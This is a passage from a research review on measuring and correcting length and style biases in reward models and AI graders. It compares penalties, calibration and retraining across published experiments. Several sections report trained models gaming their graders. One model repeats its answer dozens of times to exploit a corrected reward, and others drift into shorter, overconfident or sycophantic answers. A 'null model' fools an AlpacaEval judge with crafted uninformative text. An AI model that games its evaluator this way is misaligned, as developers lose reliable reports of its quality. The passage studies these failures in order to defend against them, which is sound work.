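Fairness researchers call unconditional independence "demographic parity" and conditional independence "equalized odds". Unconditional independence can be appropriate when the text causes the label, such as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful. Conditional independence suits data where the label causes the text, such as when a reviewer decides on a star rating and then writes the review.

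Using the wrong condition can make a model worse. In one test, Veitch and colleagues trained a model to predict the rating from the review, after altering the words "the" and "a" in a way that correlated with the rating. With the conditional penalty, changing these words altered only 1.4% of predictions. With the unconditional penalty, it altered 2.8% at best, and the model was less accurate. In another test, on the wording of product reviews, the unconditional penalty made the model more sensitive to the feature it was meant to ignore.

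Wang and colleagues start from unconditional independence because people state a preference after reading the answers. But this condition follows only if the parts of an answer that length doesn't affect are statistically unrelated to length. Veitch and colleagues warn that when those parts and length share a common cause, the penalty removes more information than it should. Step-by-step reasoning can be such a cause.

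### When longer answers really are better

Suppose 80 of 100 long answers are correct, but only 40 of 100 short ones. The table shows how many answers of each kind three graders pass:

| Grader | Long, correct (80) | Long, incorrect (20) | Short, correct (40) | Short, incorrect (60) | Wrong marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Biased towards length | 80 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
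| Independent of length | 60 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 |

The biased grader passes 90 long answers and 30 short ones. Unconditional independence requires equal pass rates, so the third grader passes 60 of each, failing 20 correct long answers and passing 20 incorrect short ones. It makes 40 mistakes, twice as many as the biased grader, and any grader that passes equal shares of these long and short answers makes at least that many. Calibration by local regression also assumes that quality is unrelated to length, but a developer can undo a subtraction more easily than retraining.

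Conditional independence avoids the problem by comparing long and short answers separately among correct answers and among incorrect ones. The perfect grader passes every correct answer and no incorrect one, so its penalty is zero even though long and short answers differ in quality. The biased grader is penalized because it passes all the long correct answers but only 75% of the short ones, and half of the long incorrect answers but none of the short ones.

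Every answer used in the penalty needs a correctness label from a source that length doesn't influence, such as an answer key or a program that tests code. Each of the four groups also needs enough answers. Only a tenth of the answers in this example are long and incorrect, so a training batch of 32 would contain about three of them, too few to estimate a distribution well. Open-ended questions have no answer key, so a developer would need trusted quality ratings on a scale with several levels. If the only labels are "good" and "bad", the penalty still erases quality differences between answers with the same label, such as the advantage of a well-explained correct answer over a bare one.

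The conditional version that Wang and colleagues tested groups answers by whether they won or lost their comparison. These labels are easier to get because preference data already includes them, but they are relative, since a good answer can lose to a better one. They also contain the annotators' biases. If annotators had approved exactly the answers that the biased grader passes in the table, the grader's verdicts would match every label and its penalty would be zero.

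### The sycophancy experiment

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on a sycophancy dataset of 1,727 semi-synthetic examples. In each prompt, the user asks a question, then says they think they know the answer but aren't sure. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer with 80% probability and to the rejected answer otherwise, so a reward model could learn to give answers higher scores just for containing the phrase.

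They then trained Llama 3 8B on each reward model's scores, generated 50 answers to every test prompt, and measured the share of prompts for which all 50 answers contained the phrase. It was 92.67% with the ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one.

This measure may exaggerate the improvement. If the phrase were equally likely in every answer, a 97% chance of using it would produce a figure of about 20%, since 0.97 to the 50th power is 0.22. Prompts surely differ, so the true rate may be much lower, but it can't be determined from the published figures. The test also has little to do with undue agreement, because the user's suggested answer is always correct in these prompts, which makes "Yes, you are right" a true statement. The experiment shows that the penalties can weaken a planted association with a phrase, which is easier than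 teaching a reward model to distinguish justified agreement from flattery.

The conditional penalty didn't always work better. In another experiment, the researchers planted associations between the topic of a review and its sentiment, then trained models to classify the sentiment. On film reviews, the average size of the bias fell from 18.2 with the ordinary reward model to 11.7 with the unconditional penalty and 6.2 with the conditional one. But for reviews that mentioned the topic, average accuracy rose from 74% to 88% with the unconditional penalty and fell to 58% with the conditional one. On restaurant reviews, both penalties raised accuracy to well above 90%. The researchers left explaining this difference to future work.

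### Penalising information about length

DIR, the method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, penalises mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, so like MMD it can detect relationships that a correlation misses. The goal is to

maximise I(preference; question and answers) − λ × I(preference; bias feature)

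where I is the mutual information and "preference" is the reward model's prediction of which answer wins. Maximising the first term amounts to ordinary training with the ranking loss. Nobody can calculate the second term exactly, so the researchers estimate an upper limit on it with a small second network. This network looks at the difference between the reward model's activations for the preferred and the rejected answer, and predicts whether the preferred one is longer. The penalty is

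average log-probability of the pair's own label − average log-probability of labels from all pairs in the batch

where each label is "longer" or "shorter". Suppose the two labels are equally common and the network always gives 90% to the right one. The first average is ln 0.9, or −0.11, and the second is halfway between ln 0.9 and ln 0.1, or −1.20, so the penalty is 1.10. If the network can do no better than 50%, both averages are the same and the penalty is zero. Training alternates between improving this network and changing the reward model so that the network's task gets harder.

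Because the activations are always the winner's minus the loser's, this penalty is in effect conditional on the preference label. Longer answers may still win more often than shorter ones, as long as the activations don't reveal whether the longer or the shorter answer won. This protects some real quality but, like the winner–loser split in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, leaves any bias in the preference labels in place. The penalty also treats a difference of ten words the same as a difference of a thousand.

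With λ at 1, the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench fell modestly, from 0.533 to 0.468. With λ at 10, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 64.4% on the Hard comparisons, where the correct answer has the plainer style, but fell from 88.9% to 74.9% on the Easy ones. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 69.4% to 70.2%.

The researchers nevertheless call this an overcorrection because accuracy on RewardBench dropped sharply. They are probably right. Shorter answers are usually better on RewardBench, so a weaker preference for length should have raised accuracy. The drop suggests that the stronger penalty also removed information about quality.

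DIR can handle several biases by adding a prediction network for each, though the corrections then interfere with each other somewhat. In a test on data with planted flattery, the length penalty alone lowered the correlation with length from 0.481 to 0.424. Adding a flattery penalty raised it to 0.445.

### Training a step grader with a length estimator

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, apply a penalty to graders that mark each step of a mathematical solution, known as process reward models. They found that such graders gave higher marks to steps that someone had merely repeated or reworded at greater length. Their method trains two networks together, a grader with output r and a bias estimator with output b. The loss is

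cross-entropy of r × σ(b) against correctness labels + λ₁ × (correlation of r with length)² − λ₂ × (correlation of b with length)²

The first term makes the combined output predict whether a step is correct, while the other two discourage the grader from tracking length and encourage the estimator to do so. The researchers also add random noise to the estimator's input, so that it can't easily learn what the step means. When marking new steps, they use

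adjusted score = r × σ(b) − c × σ(b) − α × length

where c and α are constants. They describe this as subtracting the part of the score that comes from length. But the first two terms equal (r − c) × σ(b), so a higher estimate b lowers the score only when r is below c. For a step the grader likes, it raises the score. The loss also rewards the estimator for a strong negative correlation with length as much as for a positive one. The correction is therefore less clean than the causal argument for it suggests, and only the last term is certain to count against long steps.

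CoLD worked in the main experiment, where the grader chose the best of 16 solutions to problems from two mathematics benchmarks. Each solution was either Llama 3 70B's own work or a padded version of it. With CoLD, the share of correct choices rose from 57.9% to 61.5%, and the average length of the chosen solutions fell from 440 to 258 tokens. With solutions from two smaller models, accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points.

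The fall in length is partly due to the test's design. Eight of the 16 solutions were longer versions of the other eight, so a grader could make its choices much shorter just by picking the originals over the padded versions. The gain in accuracy is more informative, because the two versions were meant to be equally correct and choosing between them shouldn't affect accuracy. Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that joint training contributed more to this gain than the length penalty did. The penalty alone reached 58.2% accuracy, while the jointly trained networks without it reached 60.7%. Adding the penalty to those networks raised accuracy by less than a percentage point and cut the length by another 108 tokens.

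Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that very short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning, so correctness and length are related in their data. Yet they penalize r without separating correct steps from incorrect ones. They already have a correctness label for every step, from human annotators or an automatic procedure, so they could have calculated the correlation for each group with little extra work.

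### Independence does not guarantee invariance

Even if a grader satisfies the penalty perfectly, changing an answer's length may still change its score. Suppose a grader passes every long answer to a mathematics question and fails every short one, but does the opposite for factual questions. If each kind of question makes up half of the data at each length, the grader passes half of the long answers and half of the short ones, even though changing the length of any answer would reverse the verdict.

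Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that this problem is general. No set of independence conditions, conditional or unconditional, limits how often changing the feature would change the prediction. The tests by Veitch and colleagues are more encouraging, since the appropriate penalty made predictions less sensitive to edits to the text. But they could only show this by editing the text, so a developer who trains with a penalty still needs counterfactual pairs to test the result.

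## Experiments that set adjustment against retraining

Retraining an evaluator usually takes more work than adjusting its scores, so a developer needs to know whether it works better. None of the studies discussed here applies both regression adjustment and retraining on counterfactual pairs to the same reward model. The closest evidence comes from experiments that compare simpler adjustments with other kinds of retraining, and from separate papers that started with the same model.

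### A length penalty against retrained reward models

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, which introduced DIR, tested it by using several rewards to train two chatbots on 20,000 prompts. The chatbots were Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already trained on preferences, and a version of Llama 3 8B trained only to follow instructions.

The one adjustment in the comparison was the usual length penalty, with its coefficient of 0.001. The other corrections all changed how the reward model was trained. DIR penalises information about length. Product of experts trains a second, smaller model to absorb the effect of length. ALBM learns separate scores for length and quality and weights them to suit each question. InfoRM compresses the reward model's activations without targeting any particular bias. The table gives each chatbot's average score on nine tests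 of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following:

| Reward used in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.8 | 55.7 |
| Ordinary reward model | 63.3 | 56.9 |
| Length penalty | 61.4 | 56.5 |
| Product of experts | 63.1 | 57.9 |
| ALBM | 63.9 | 57.7 |
| InfoRM | 62.8 | 55.3 |
| DIR | 66.2 | 59.3 |

DIR did best on both chatbots, and the length penalty did worse than the ordinary reward model on both. But about three-quarters of DIR's gain on Llama 3.1 came from one trivia test, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. The ordinary reward model raised it to 49.0% and the length penalty to 47.2%. Training on general chat prompts is unlikely to teach a model that many facts, so much of the gain probably came from changes in how it phrases its answers.

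The penalty's poor result on Llama 3.1 is also odd. The penalty lowered MMLU accuracy from 72.3% to 65.1%, while every other method kept it within half a point of its starting value. The same penalty didn't change the other chatbot's MMLU score. An unlucky or badly tuned training run could explain this, and the averages have no error bars.

A fixed penalty is a weak form of adjustment. Huang and colleagues tried three adjustments on the same eight reward models and measured how much a chatbot's win rate varied when they asked it to be brief or wordy. The variation averaged 21% with the fixed penalty, 13% with AlpacaEval's regression and 10% with local regression. Comparing DIR with either regression would be a better test of whether retraining is worth the effort.

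The DIR experiments also compare DIR with simply removing the biased examples from the training data. The researchers planted comparisons that falsely labelled bold or list-formatted answers as better. An ordinary reward model trained on data that included these comparisons chose bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Removing the biased examples lowered these rates to 49.0% and 52.5%, and DIR lowered them to 51.2% and 52.0%.

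Removing the planted examples and using DIR reduced the bias about equally well, but removing the examples lowered accuracy on all four parts of RewardBench by 4 to 8 points, while DIR raised it on three. The planted examples made up only about 2% of the data and had false labels, so discarding them should have done little harm. The filter may also have removed useful comparisons, or the training runs may have differed in some other way, so this result isn't good evidence that filtering damages a reward model.

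### Adjusting and retraining a step grader

Zheng and colleagues come closest to a direct test, using a grader that marks each step of a mathematical solution. They compared their own method, CoLD, with a length penalty and with the local regression of Huang and colleagues. They also tried a version of CoLD that trains only the bias estimator and leaves the grader alone, which makes it an adjustment. In each case the corrected grader chose the best of 16 solutions, and the table gives the share of correct choices, averaged over two benchmarks:

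| Correction | Llama 3 70B's solutions | Mistral 7B's solutions | MuggleMath 13B's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| Length penalty | 58.2% | 48.4% | 44.7% |
| Local regression | 54.3% | 41.2% | 37.1% |
| Bias estimator and penalty, same grader | 60.1% | 49.2% | 45.5% |
| Full CoLD, grader retrained | 61.5% | 49.3% | 45.9% |

(The paper prints 47.2% for local regression in the first column, but its two benchmark scores, 39.0% and 69.6%, average 54.3%.)

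Retraining improved accuracy more than adjustment did, but adjustment alone achieved most of the gain. On Llama's solutions, the bias estimator and penalty gained 2.2 of the 3.6 points that retraining gained. On Mistral's, they came within a tenth of a point of retraining. The estimator took about three hours to train on one consumer graphics card, while joint training took about five hours on four much more powerful cards. Adjustment also raised the accuracy of three graders built by other groups by 0.5 to 2.2 points on Llama's solutions, though it made one of them slightly less accurate on Mistral's.

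Local regression, the best of the three adjustments in the AlpacaEval comparison, did worst here and lowered accuracy in all six tests. One likely reason is that solutions to hard problems tend to be longer and are more often wrong. A single curve fitted to the solutions to all problems could then slope downwards with length, and subtracting it would favour long solutions. With local regression, the chosen solutions did get longer in four of the six tests.

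These results don't carry over easily to ordinary reward models. Half of the solutions in the test were padded copies, which favors any method that penalizes length. In this paper, as in the DIR paper, the researchers had developed the method that performed best.

### One reward model, adjusted and retrained

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, built 8,504 pairs of answers in which the worse answer has qualities that evaluators tend to overrate. For some pairs, GPT-4 slightly altered a question and wrote a good answer to the altered version, which served as a polished but off-topic answer to the original. For the rest, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate flaw, such as a fluent description of the kookaburra that places it in Korea. The researchers dropped any pair that two existing evaluators both judged correctly.

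The answers in these pairs differ in correctness as well as style, so the pairs aren't strictly counterfactual. They teach a model to reject attractive answers that are wrong, which is less likely to make it dislike attractive answers in general. Park and colleagues still warn that a collection of counterexamples introduces the opposite bias, and they recommend using it only alongside other preference data.

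In August 2024, Huang and colleagues checked the ten highest-ranked reward models on RewardBench for length bias. They measured how much a chatbot's win rate changed when they asked it to be brief or wordy, and how often the reward model chose correctly on 17 pairs designed to reveal length bias. Eight of the ten did badly on both measures. The exceptions were internlm2-20b-reward and the model trained on the OffsetBias data. The 17 pairs come from a benchmark by Park and colleagues, who also created the OffsetBias data. The win-rate measure doesn't come from that benchmark, and its results closely matched those on the pairs.

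The ten models differ in size, underlying network and training data, so this doesn't prove that the OffsetBias data made the difference. One of the eight biased models was a smaller relative of internlm2-20b-reward, so size or another difference within that family may matter too.

A better comparison is with FsfairX, the model Park and colleagues started from, which was also among the eight. FsfairX chose correctly on 7 of the 17 length pairs, and the OffsetBias version on 14. But to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned, the researchers trained a new reward model on the OffsetBias pairs and some of FsfairX's original data, then merged its weights with those of FsfairX. Without a merged model whose training left out the new pairs, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the merging.

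Their experiment on judges has the control that this one lacks. They trained two judges from Llama 3 8B on the same 268,000 preferences and added the OffsetBias pairs for only one of them. The pairs raised accuracy on the whole bias benchmark from 66.3% to 85.0%. On length, however, most of the improvement came from ordinary preference data, which raised accuracy from 23.5% to 76.5%. The OffsetBias pairs raised it further to 85.3%.

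The retrained reward model also got worse on the part of the benchmark that tests whether an evaluator prefers a familiar saying or fact to the answer the question asked for. FsfairX got 11 of these 12 pairs right, and the retrained model got 7. With so few pairs the drop could be chance, but it is a reason to test for biases other than the one being corrected. Over all 80 pairs, the score rose only from 57 to 62.

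Because other researchers had calibrated FsfairX by local regression, its RewardBench results offer a rough comparison of the two approaches:

| Correction to FsfairX | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local regression, in *Debiasing Reward Models* | 86.7% | 90.1% | 3.4 points |
| Retraining with OffsetBias data and merging | 85.8% | 89.8% | 4.0 points |

The papers start from different figures, presumably because they average the benchmark's parts differently, so the difference between their gains means little. On this evidence, an adjustment that needs no new data and takes seconds did about as well as retraining.

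However, any correction that favours short answers has an advantage on RewardBench, and results on RM-Bench showed that calibration had overcorrected FsfairX. Retraining may also have overcorrected, though less. The retrained model's accuracy rose from 65.1% to 80.7% on Chat Hard, where the better answer is usually shorter, and fell from 99.4% to 97.2% on ordinary Chat, where it is usually longer. Running both corrected models on RM-Bench would be an easy way to find out which one overcorrects more.

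### The comparison from algorithmic fairness

Fairness researchers have tested the same choice on a much larger scale. Suppose a model predicts who has a high income, and its error rates differ between racial groups. An analyst can adjust its output by setting a different pass mark for each group so that the error rates match, or can alter the training data or the training loss.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on six datasets, most of which came from a US Census Bureau survey. For each of five main prediction tasks, they trained 1,000 models, some in the ordinary way and others with one of five fairness methods. They picked the model with the most accurate underlying scores, ignoring fairness, and adjusted only its pass marks. At every level of remaining difference between the groups' error rates, the adjusted model was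 at least as accurate as all the others, within the margin of error.

Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier studies had favoured retraining for two reasons. A retrained model may do better simply because its underlying scores are more accurate. It may also leave some of the difference between groups in place, while the standard adjustment removes all of it and loses more accuracy as a result. They addressed the first problem with a step they call unprocessing, which resets a retrained model's pass marks for accuracy alone and so shows how good its scores are. They addressed the second by relaxing the adjustment so that it left the same difference between groups as the retrained model.

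Studies of AI evaluators have both problems. The DIR experiments, for example, compare a penalty at one strength with retraining at one strength, without matching the length bias that remains after each. A better experiment would start from one reward model, vary the strength of each correction, and compare accuracy at equal levels of remaining bias. Existing methods allow this, since Huang and colleagues' calibration has a constant that sets how much of the curve to subtract, and DIR has the weight λ.

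Such an experiment may not favour adjustment too. In the theory behind Cruz and Hardt's result, adjusting a model is close to optimal if its scores are already close to the best possible predictions. Income predictions from a table of survey answers may meet that condition, but a reward model like FsfairX, which did no better than chance on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, doesn't. If a reward model can't distinguish useful detail from padding, adjusting its scores for length won't give it that ability, but retraining it on good examples might.

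The other conditions hold only in part:

- The analyst must know which group each case belongs to. This is easy for length or bold type, but hard for sycophancy.
- Matching error rates takes many correct labels in every group. Even the smallest of the five main datasets had about 120,000 people for choosing the pass marks. Few evaluators have a labelled sample anywhere near that size.
- The cases must come from the same source as those used to set the adjustment. Cruz and Hardt split each dataset at random, which resembles a leaderboard with a fixed set of questions. It doesn't resemble training a chatbot on the scores, because the training changes the answers.
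- The output must be a yes-or-no decision. A pass mark suits a grader, but a reward model also has to rank answers of different lengths against each other.

Cruz and Hardt didn't test text and left it to future work. Their result is a good reason to include a well-fitted adjustment in any study of retraining, but not to assume that the adjustment will outperform retraining.

### What each correction costs

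When two corrections work about equally well, the choice depends on what they require:

| | Regression on scores | Correction from human labels | Retraining on new pairs | Retraining with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Human labels | None to fit, some to check the result | A few hundred for an average, up to tens of thousands for single comparisons | Usually the original preference data, and some to check the result | The original preference data, and some to check the result |
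| Generated pairs | None | None | 500 to 1,000 per bias in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 8,504 in OffsetBias | None |
| Computing | 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 answers | Very little for the simple formulas | Writing and filtering the pairs, then training | For DIR, 67 minutes on eight GPUs, against 50 for ordinary training |
| Transparency | Anyone can see how much each score changed | Anyone can check the labels and error rates | The pairs can be public, but their effect on a given score is hard to trace | The penalty can be public, but its effect on a given score is hard to trace |
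| Old scores | Comparable after recalculation from stored raw scores | Comparable if the labels also suit the older models | Not comparable until the new evaluator scores the old answers | Not comparable until the new evaluator scores the old answers |

Some methods fall between these columns. Projection needs access to the weights but no retraining. CoLD's lighter version trains a second network and leaves the grader unchanged.

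The last row matters most for leaderboards. An operator who changes a regression can recalculate every past result from stored votes, but one who retrains the judge must pay to run it again on every old answer, and may no longer have all of them.

A regression can correct only the features that someone thought to measure, while some kinds of retraining, such as the CROME method of Srivastava and colleagues, don't need a list of biases. The table leaves out this advantage of retraining.

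### Adjusting an evaluator after retraining it

A developer can also combine retraining with adjustment. In three of Cruz and Hardt's five main tasks, the model with the most accurate underlying scores was one they had trained with a fairness method, so the best result came from using both. The retraining may have helped only by chance or because it used more computing, but it didn't prevent the adjustment from working.

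Only CoLD provides direct evidence on evaluators. In its experiments, the length penalty slightly raised the retrained grader's accuracy on Llama's solutions, and raised it from 45.5% to 45.9% on MuggleMath's.

The adjustment has to be estimated again after retraining. If a reward model scores a long answer 0.8 points too high and retraining removes 0.6 points of that bias, subtracting the old estimate of 0.8 would leave the score 0.6 points too low. With a new estimate, only the remaining 0.2 would be subtracted. A fixed length penalty carries the same risk, because its size doesn't depend on how much bias is left.

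Local regression adapts automatically if the developer fits it to the retrained model's scores. Huang and colleagues found that it reversed few preferences in models whose scores had little correlation with length, so it should change little in a model that retraining has already corrected. But after successful retraining, a larger share of the remaining correlation is likely to reflect quality, and local regression would remove that share too.

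Adjustment may be most useful when retraining has overcorrected a bias. For example, the Allen Institute model was biased against verbose mathematical solutions, possibly because of how its training data was curated. Projection largely corrected this bias, while a length penalty would have made it worse.

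## How corrections fail when the answers change

A developer estimates a correction on one collection of answers and then applies it to others, which may differ for two reasons. New models may write differently from the ones the developer studied, though they expose flaws in the correction only by chance. The developer may also use the corrected scores to select answers or train a model, which shifts the answers towards those the scores still overrate.

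### Answers outside the range of the data

The earlier calibration curve put the usual score at 3.9 for answers of 600 characters and 4.7 for 1,800. If the developer had fitted it only to answers of up to 2,000 characters, the data would not show how to correct the score of a new model's 6,000-character answer. Suppose that answer scores 6.0. If the curve continues in a straight line, the usual score at that length is 7.5, and the answer is 1.5 points below it. If the curve levels off at 2,000 characters, the usual score stays at 4.8, and the answer is 1.2 points above it.

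Every length correction relies on a guess like this. A fixed penalty keeps growing linearly with length, while the tanh in AlpacaEval's regression levels off. That regression also extrapolates to shorter answers when all of a chatbot's answers are longer than the baseline's, because it then predicts a win rate for equal-length answers that the chatbot never wrote.

A test by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, shows how abruptly a grader can fail outside its usual range. They trained a network, called a critic, to predict whether a language model's solution to a mathematics problem would turn out to be right. They then set a pass mark using solutions written under a limit of 5,120 tokens. To see whether the mark still worked under other limits, they had the model write new solutions under each one. They also tried a cheaper test, which cut existing long solutions to the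 same length. The table shows how many of the solutions above the pass mark were correct:

| Token limit | Solutions finished | Correct, new solutions | Correct, cut solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% |
| 2,048 | 17.9% | 67.5% | 91.9% |
| 5,120 | 73.5% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| 8,192 | 94.1% | 89.6% | 89.7% |
| 12,288 | 96.7% | 89.4% | – |

The pass mark worked well at higher token limits but was useless at 1,024 tokens. The test on truncated solutions didn't reveal this because the model had finished the full versions, often correctly. When the model was actually limited to 1,024 tokens, it almost never reached an answer.

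For a smaller shift, refitting was enough. When Li and colleagues re-estimated their length correction at a limit of 4,096 tokens, short solutions still scored 0.049 higher than long ones with the same outcome, and they had to multiply the correction by 1.7 to close the gap. A model trained with the scaled correction did about as well as those trained at 5,120 tokens, even though about half of its training solutions were unfinished.

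Answers can also be unusual in ways unrelated to length. In *Null Models Achieve High Win Rates* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng and others showed that a "model" can get a very high length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval by answering every instruction with the same uninformative text, crafted to confuse the judge. The text's advantage didn't come from its length, so the adjustment couldn't remove it. AlpacaEval's close agreement with Chatbot Arena hadn't ruled this out, because that comparison covered only real chatbots.

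### Choosing among answers to the same prompt

Best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, so what matters is the within-prompt correlation between length and score. Calibration by local regression instead removes the pooled correlation, across the answers to all prompts together. ODIN's reward model still favoured long answers after its pooled correlation had fallen almost to zero. Subtracting a pooled trend can even create a bias that wasn't there before, as a small example shows:

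| Question | Length (words) | Raw score | Score minus 0.6 per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Simple | 200 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Simple | 300 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Complex | 500 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Complex | 600 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Complex | 700 | 3.8 | −0.4 |

The answers to the complex question are longer and score higher. The best-fit line through all six points rises by 0.6 per 100 words, and subtracting it lowers the pooled correlation between length and score from 0.92 to zero. But the raw scores had no length bias within either question. The subtraction changes the within-question correlation from 0 to −0.93, so the highest-scoring answer to each question is now the shortest instead of the one of middle length.

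The same thing happened with real reward models. Lamparth and colleagues had five of them choose the best of many answers to each AlpacaEval prompt. They did this without a correction, with local-regression calibration, and with the projection that removes a length direction from the activations. Fein and colleagues report that the test used 512 prompts with 64 answers each. The win rates below compare each corrected model's choices with its uncorrected ones, after adjusting for length:

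| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | Calibrated | Projected | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

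Calibration cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 but raised the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.103 to 0.116. All three Skywork models had mildly favoured longer answers. After calibration they favoured shorter ones, two of them more strongly than they had favoured longer ones. Projection lowered the within-prompt average to about 0.04.

On school mathematics problems, calibration created the opposite bias, with all five models ending up favouring longer solutions. The average within-prompt correlation rose from 0.076 to 0.096. This probably happened because hard problems tend to have long solutions, which also led local regression to favour long solutions in the CoLD tests. The Allen Institute model's choices were correct 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5%.

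Projection probably did better because it compares long and short answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts don't affect it. But although it brought the Allen Institute model's correlation close to zero, that model's new choices won only 46.2% of the time, the worst result in the table. So a low within-prompt correlation doesn't guarantee better choices either. On the mathematics problems, projection raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of that gain came from the old DeBERTa model.

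The comparison somewhat favours projection, because projection's developers helped run it and the team used calibration at its default strength, which Huang and colleagues allow users to adjust. Changing the strength wouldn't fix the example above, however, because any subtraction there creates a bias. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring each answer's length and score relative to the average for its prompt before estimating the correction. In the example, this gives a slope of zero and leaves the scores unchanged.

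### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

Training can push an error much further than selection can, because each step starts from answers that earlier steps have changed. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small chatbot, on the scores of a Skywork reward model. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the scores for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

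To measure accuracy and confidence together, they asked the chatbot trivia questions from a test called TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was right. The AUC in the last row measures how well these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones:

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
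| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers without hurting multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU. But with the larger penalty, the chatbot got far more trivia questions wrong and reported slightly higher confidence. Training without a penalty had neither effect, so the penalty was the cause. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU accuracy would have considered the penalty a success.

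Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, in which correcting one bias makes training exploit another feature. Their explanation is that hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure" add words, and reward models already tend to penalize them. A length penalty makes the chatbot even more likely to drop them.

The experiment is good evidence that the penalty did harm, though how much is uncertain, since the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at the larger penalty runs from 29% to 52%. The evidence for substitution is weaker. Stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence came from the chatbot being wrong more often. The researchers also didn't directly test whether the reward for confident answers drove the change.

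Some of the damage may be due to overcorrection. The larger penalty subtracts about 20 points from an answer at the 256-token limit, which is as much as the average score gap between good and bad answers for one of the Skywork models on RewardBench 2.

The general worry about substitution is still reasonable, because length is related to other features that reward models favour. The same researchers studied 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Favouring shorter replies could therefore encourage sycophancy too, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

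### Correcting a mathematics reward

The critic in *Unlocking the Critic* gave longer solutions lower scores, whereas most reward models give them higher ones. Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, the correlation between length and score was −0.43. When Li and colleagues trained a model directly on an earlier critic's scores, its solutions became 73% shorter within 100 steps and its accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 points. Meanwhile, the gap between the average score and the true success rate grew from 0.19 to 0.70.

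To correct the length bias, they estimated how the score changed with length separately for correct and incorrect solutions, then averaged the two curves. This keeps the real link between length and errors, much as conditional independence does. They then subtracted different amounts of the averaged curve from the score and trained a model on each adjusted score.

In the table, the strength of a correction is how much it varies among solutions to the same problem, as a share of the score gap between correct and incorrect solutions. Accuracy is for the 30 competition problems of AIME 2026, on which the model started at 21.2%:

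| Strength of correction | Change in length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Without a correction the solutions became shorter, and with the full curve they became longer. The 16% correction kept length nearly steady but improved accuracy only slightly. Training with the full curve at first produced the highest accuracy in the paper, above the 25.0% peak from training with an answer checker. Then the model began to repeat itself. By step 250, it stated its answer an average of 68 times per solution, up from fewer than two at the start, and almost every solution hit the token limit.

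A routine comparison of the critic's average score with the true success rate would not have revealed this problem, because the two stayed within 0.075 of each other throughout the run.

Training became stable when Li and colleagues turned the corrected score into a simple pass or fail. Once a solution passes, a higher score brings no extra reward, so the model has much less to gain from exploiting the remaining bias. In three runs of more than 300 steps, solution length stayed within 13% of its starting value. One of these models averaged 41.1% on four tests after 300 steps, compared with 40.0% before training and 41.8% for the model trained with an answer checker. The correction was still necessary, because solutions became 20% shorter within 100 steps when the researchers applied a pass mark to the uncorrected score.

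Even the stable version became less accurate. At first, the share of solutions it passed exceeded the share that were correct by at most one percentage point, but by step 300 the gap was about five points. The critic could still rank solutions as well as before, but its pass mark had become too lenient for the new ones.

Each strength of correction had only one run, lasting between 87 and 257 steps, so small differences in accuracy mean little. The changes in length are more convincing because they closely follow the strength of the correction. It is less clear how far the remedy carries over to other tasks. Pass-or-fail grading suits mathematics, where a solution is right or wrong, but would discard useful information about an essay or a piece of advice.

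### What a fixed test set cannot show

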